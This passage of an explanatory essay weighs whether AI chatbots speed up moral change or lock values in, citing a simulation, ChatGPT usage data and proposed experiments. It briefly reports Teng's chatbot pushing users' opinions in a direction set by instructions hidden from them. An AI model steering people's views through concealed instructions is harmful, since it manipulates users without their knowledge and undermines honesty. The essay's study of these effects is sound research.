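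Qiu and colleagues tested whether something similar happens with opinions in words by running a simulation in which a language model played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The authority summarised everyone's opinions on a topic, such as whether a shrinking population is good for the young, and the simulated people then updated their own. On all four topics, opinions that began spread across a scale from 0 to 1 ended up bunched near 0.1 or 0.9. Averaging alone would have left the group near its starting average, so the model's own leanings, or its way of summarising, must have pushed opinion to the extremes. The researchers also told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and gave them no new outside evidence.

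The evidence from real users is mixed. The researchers analysed about a year of conversations from a website that gave 167,062 people access to ChatGPT's models, and measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. After each of three updates to the models, the trend turned downwards, which is consistent with models trained on users' text narrowing what users wrote next. But when the researchers followed heavy users individually, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant fall. They also acknowledge that something else may have changed on the same dates. Users who mention a narrower range of topics don't necessarily agree more, since two people can mention only abortion and disagree about it completely.

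Control by a few companies could freeze values more directly. A paragraph of instructions hidden from users was enough to set the direction in which Teng's chatbot pushed. In Passaro's terms, a chatbot that everyone consults holds the best-connected position, so a company that gave it fixed moral instructions could make one outlook the usual answer for a very large number of people.

The same control could also produce sudden change, because a company can alter its chatbot's answers for every user in a single update. When control is concentrated, the direction of change depends on a few people, who could use their power to preserve existing values or to change them. Competition between companies limits this power only if their models have different values and people are willing to switch.

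### What would tell the two apart

Suppose that support for some practice rises from 50% to 90% in five years among heavy chatbot users. An optimist would call this rapid moral change, while Qiu and colleagues would call it the beginning of lock-in. Both would predict the rise, so it would not settle the dispute. They would disagree about what happens if someone then produces a strong new argument against the practice, or if news breaks of the harm it does.

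| What to observe | If AI speeds up change | If AI freezes values |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users' response to new arguments or events | At least as large as other people's, and quicker | Smaller than other people's |
| Lasting changes of mind in repeated interviews | More common among heavy users | Common at first, then rare |
| Minority opinions | Some grow into majorities | They shrink and do not recover |
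| Moral answers from successive models | Change as new reasons and evidence appear | Stay the same, or follow only what users already say |

The first row is the best test. Within weeks, the death of Savita Halappanavar changed what many Irish people were willing to say about abortion. If a similar event changed the views of people who rarely use chatbots but not those of heavy users, it would be strong evidence that chatbots freeze values, provided the two groups were alike beforehand.

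Heavy and light users of AI usually differ in other ways too, because people choose how much to use it. Qiu and colleagues therefore suggest randomised experiments, such as one using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for only some volunteers. Researchers could run such an experiment for a year, give all the volunteers the same new evidence at the end, and compare how much each group's views changed. AI companies could run such experiments on far more people, since they hold the conversations and decide when each user gets a new model, but they would be testing their own products.
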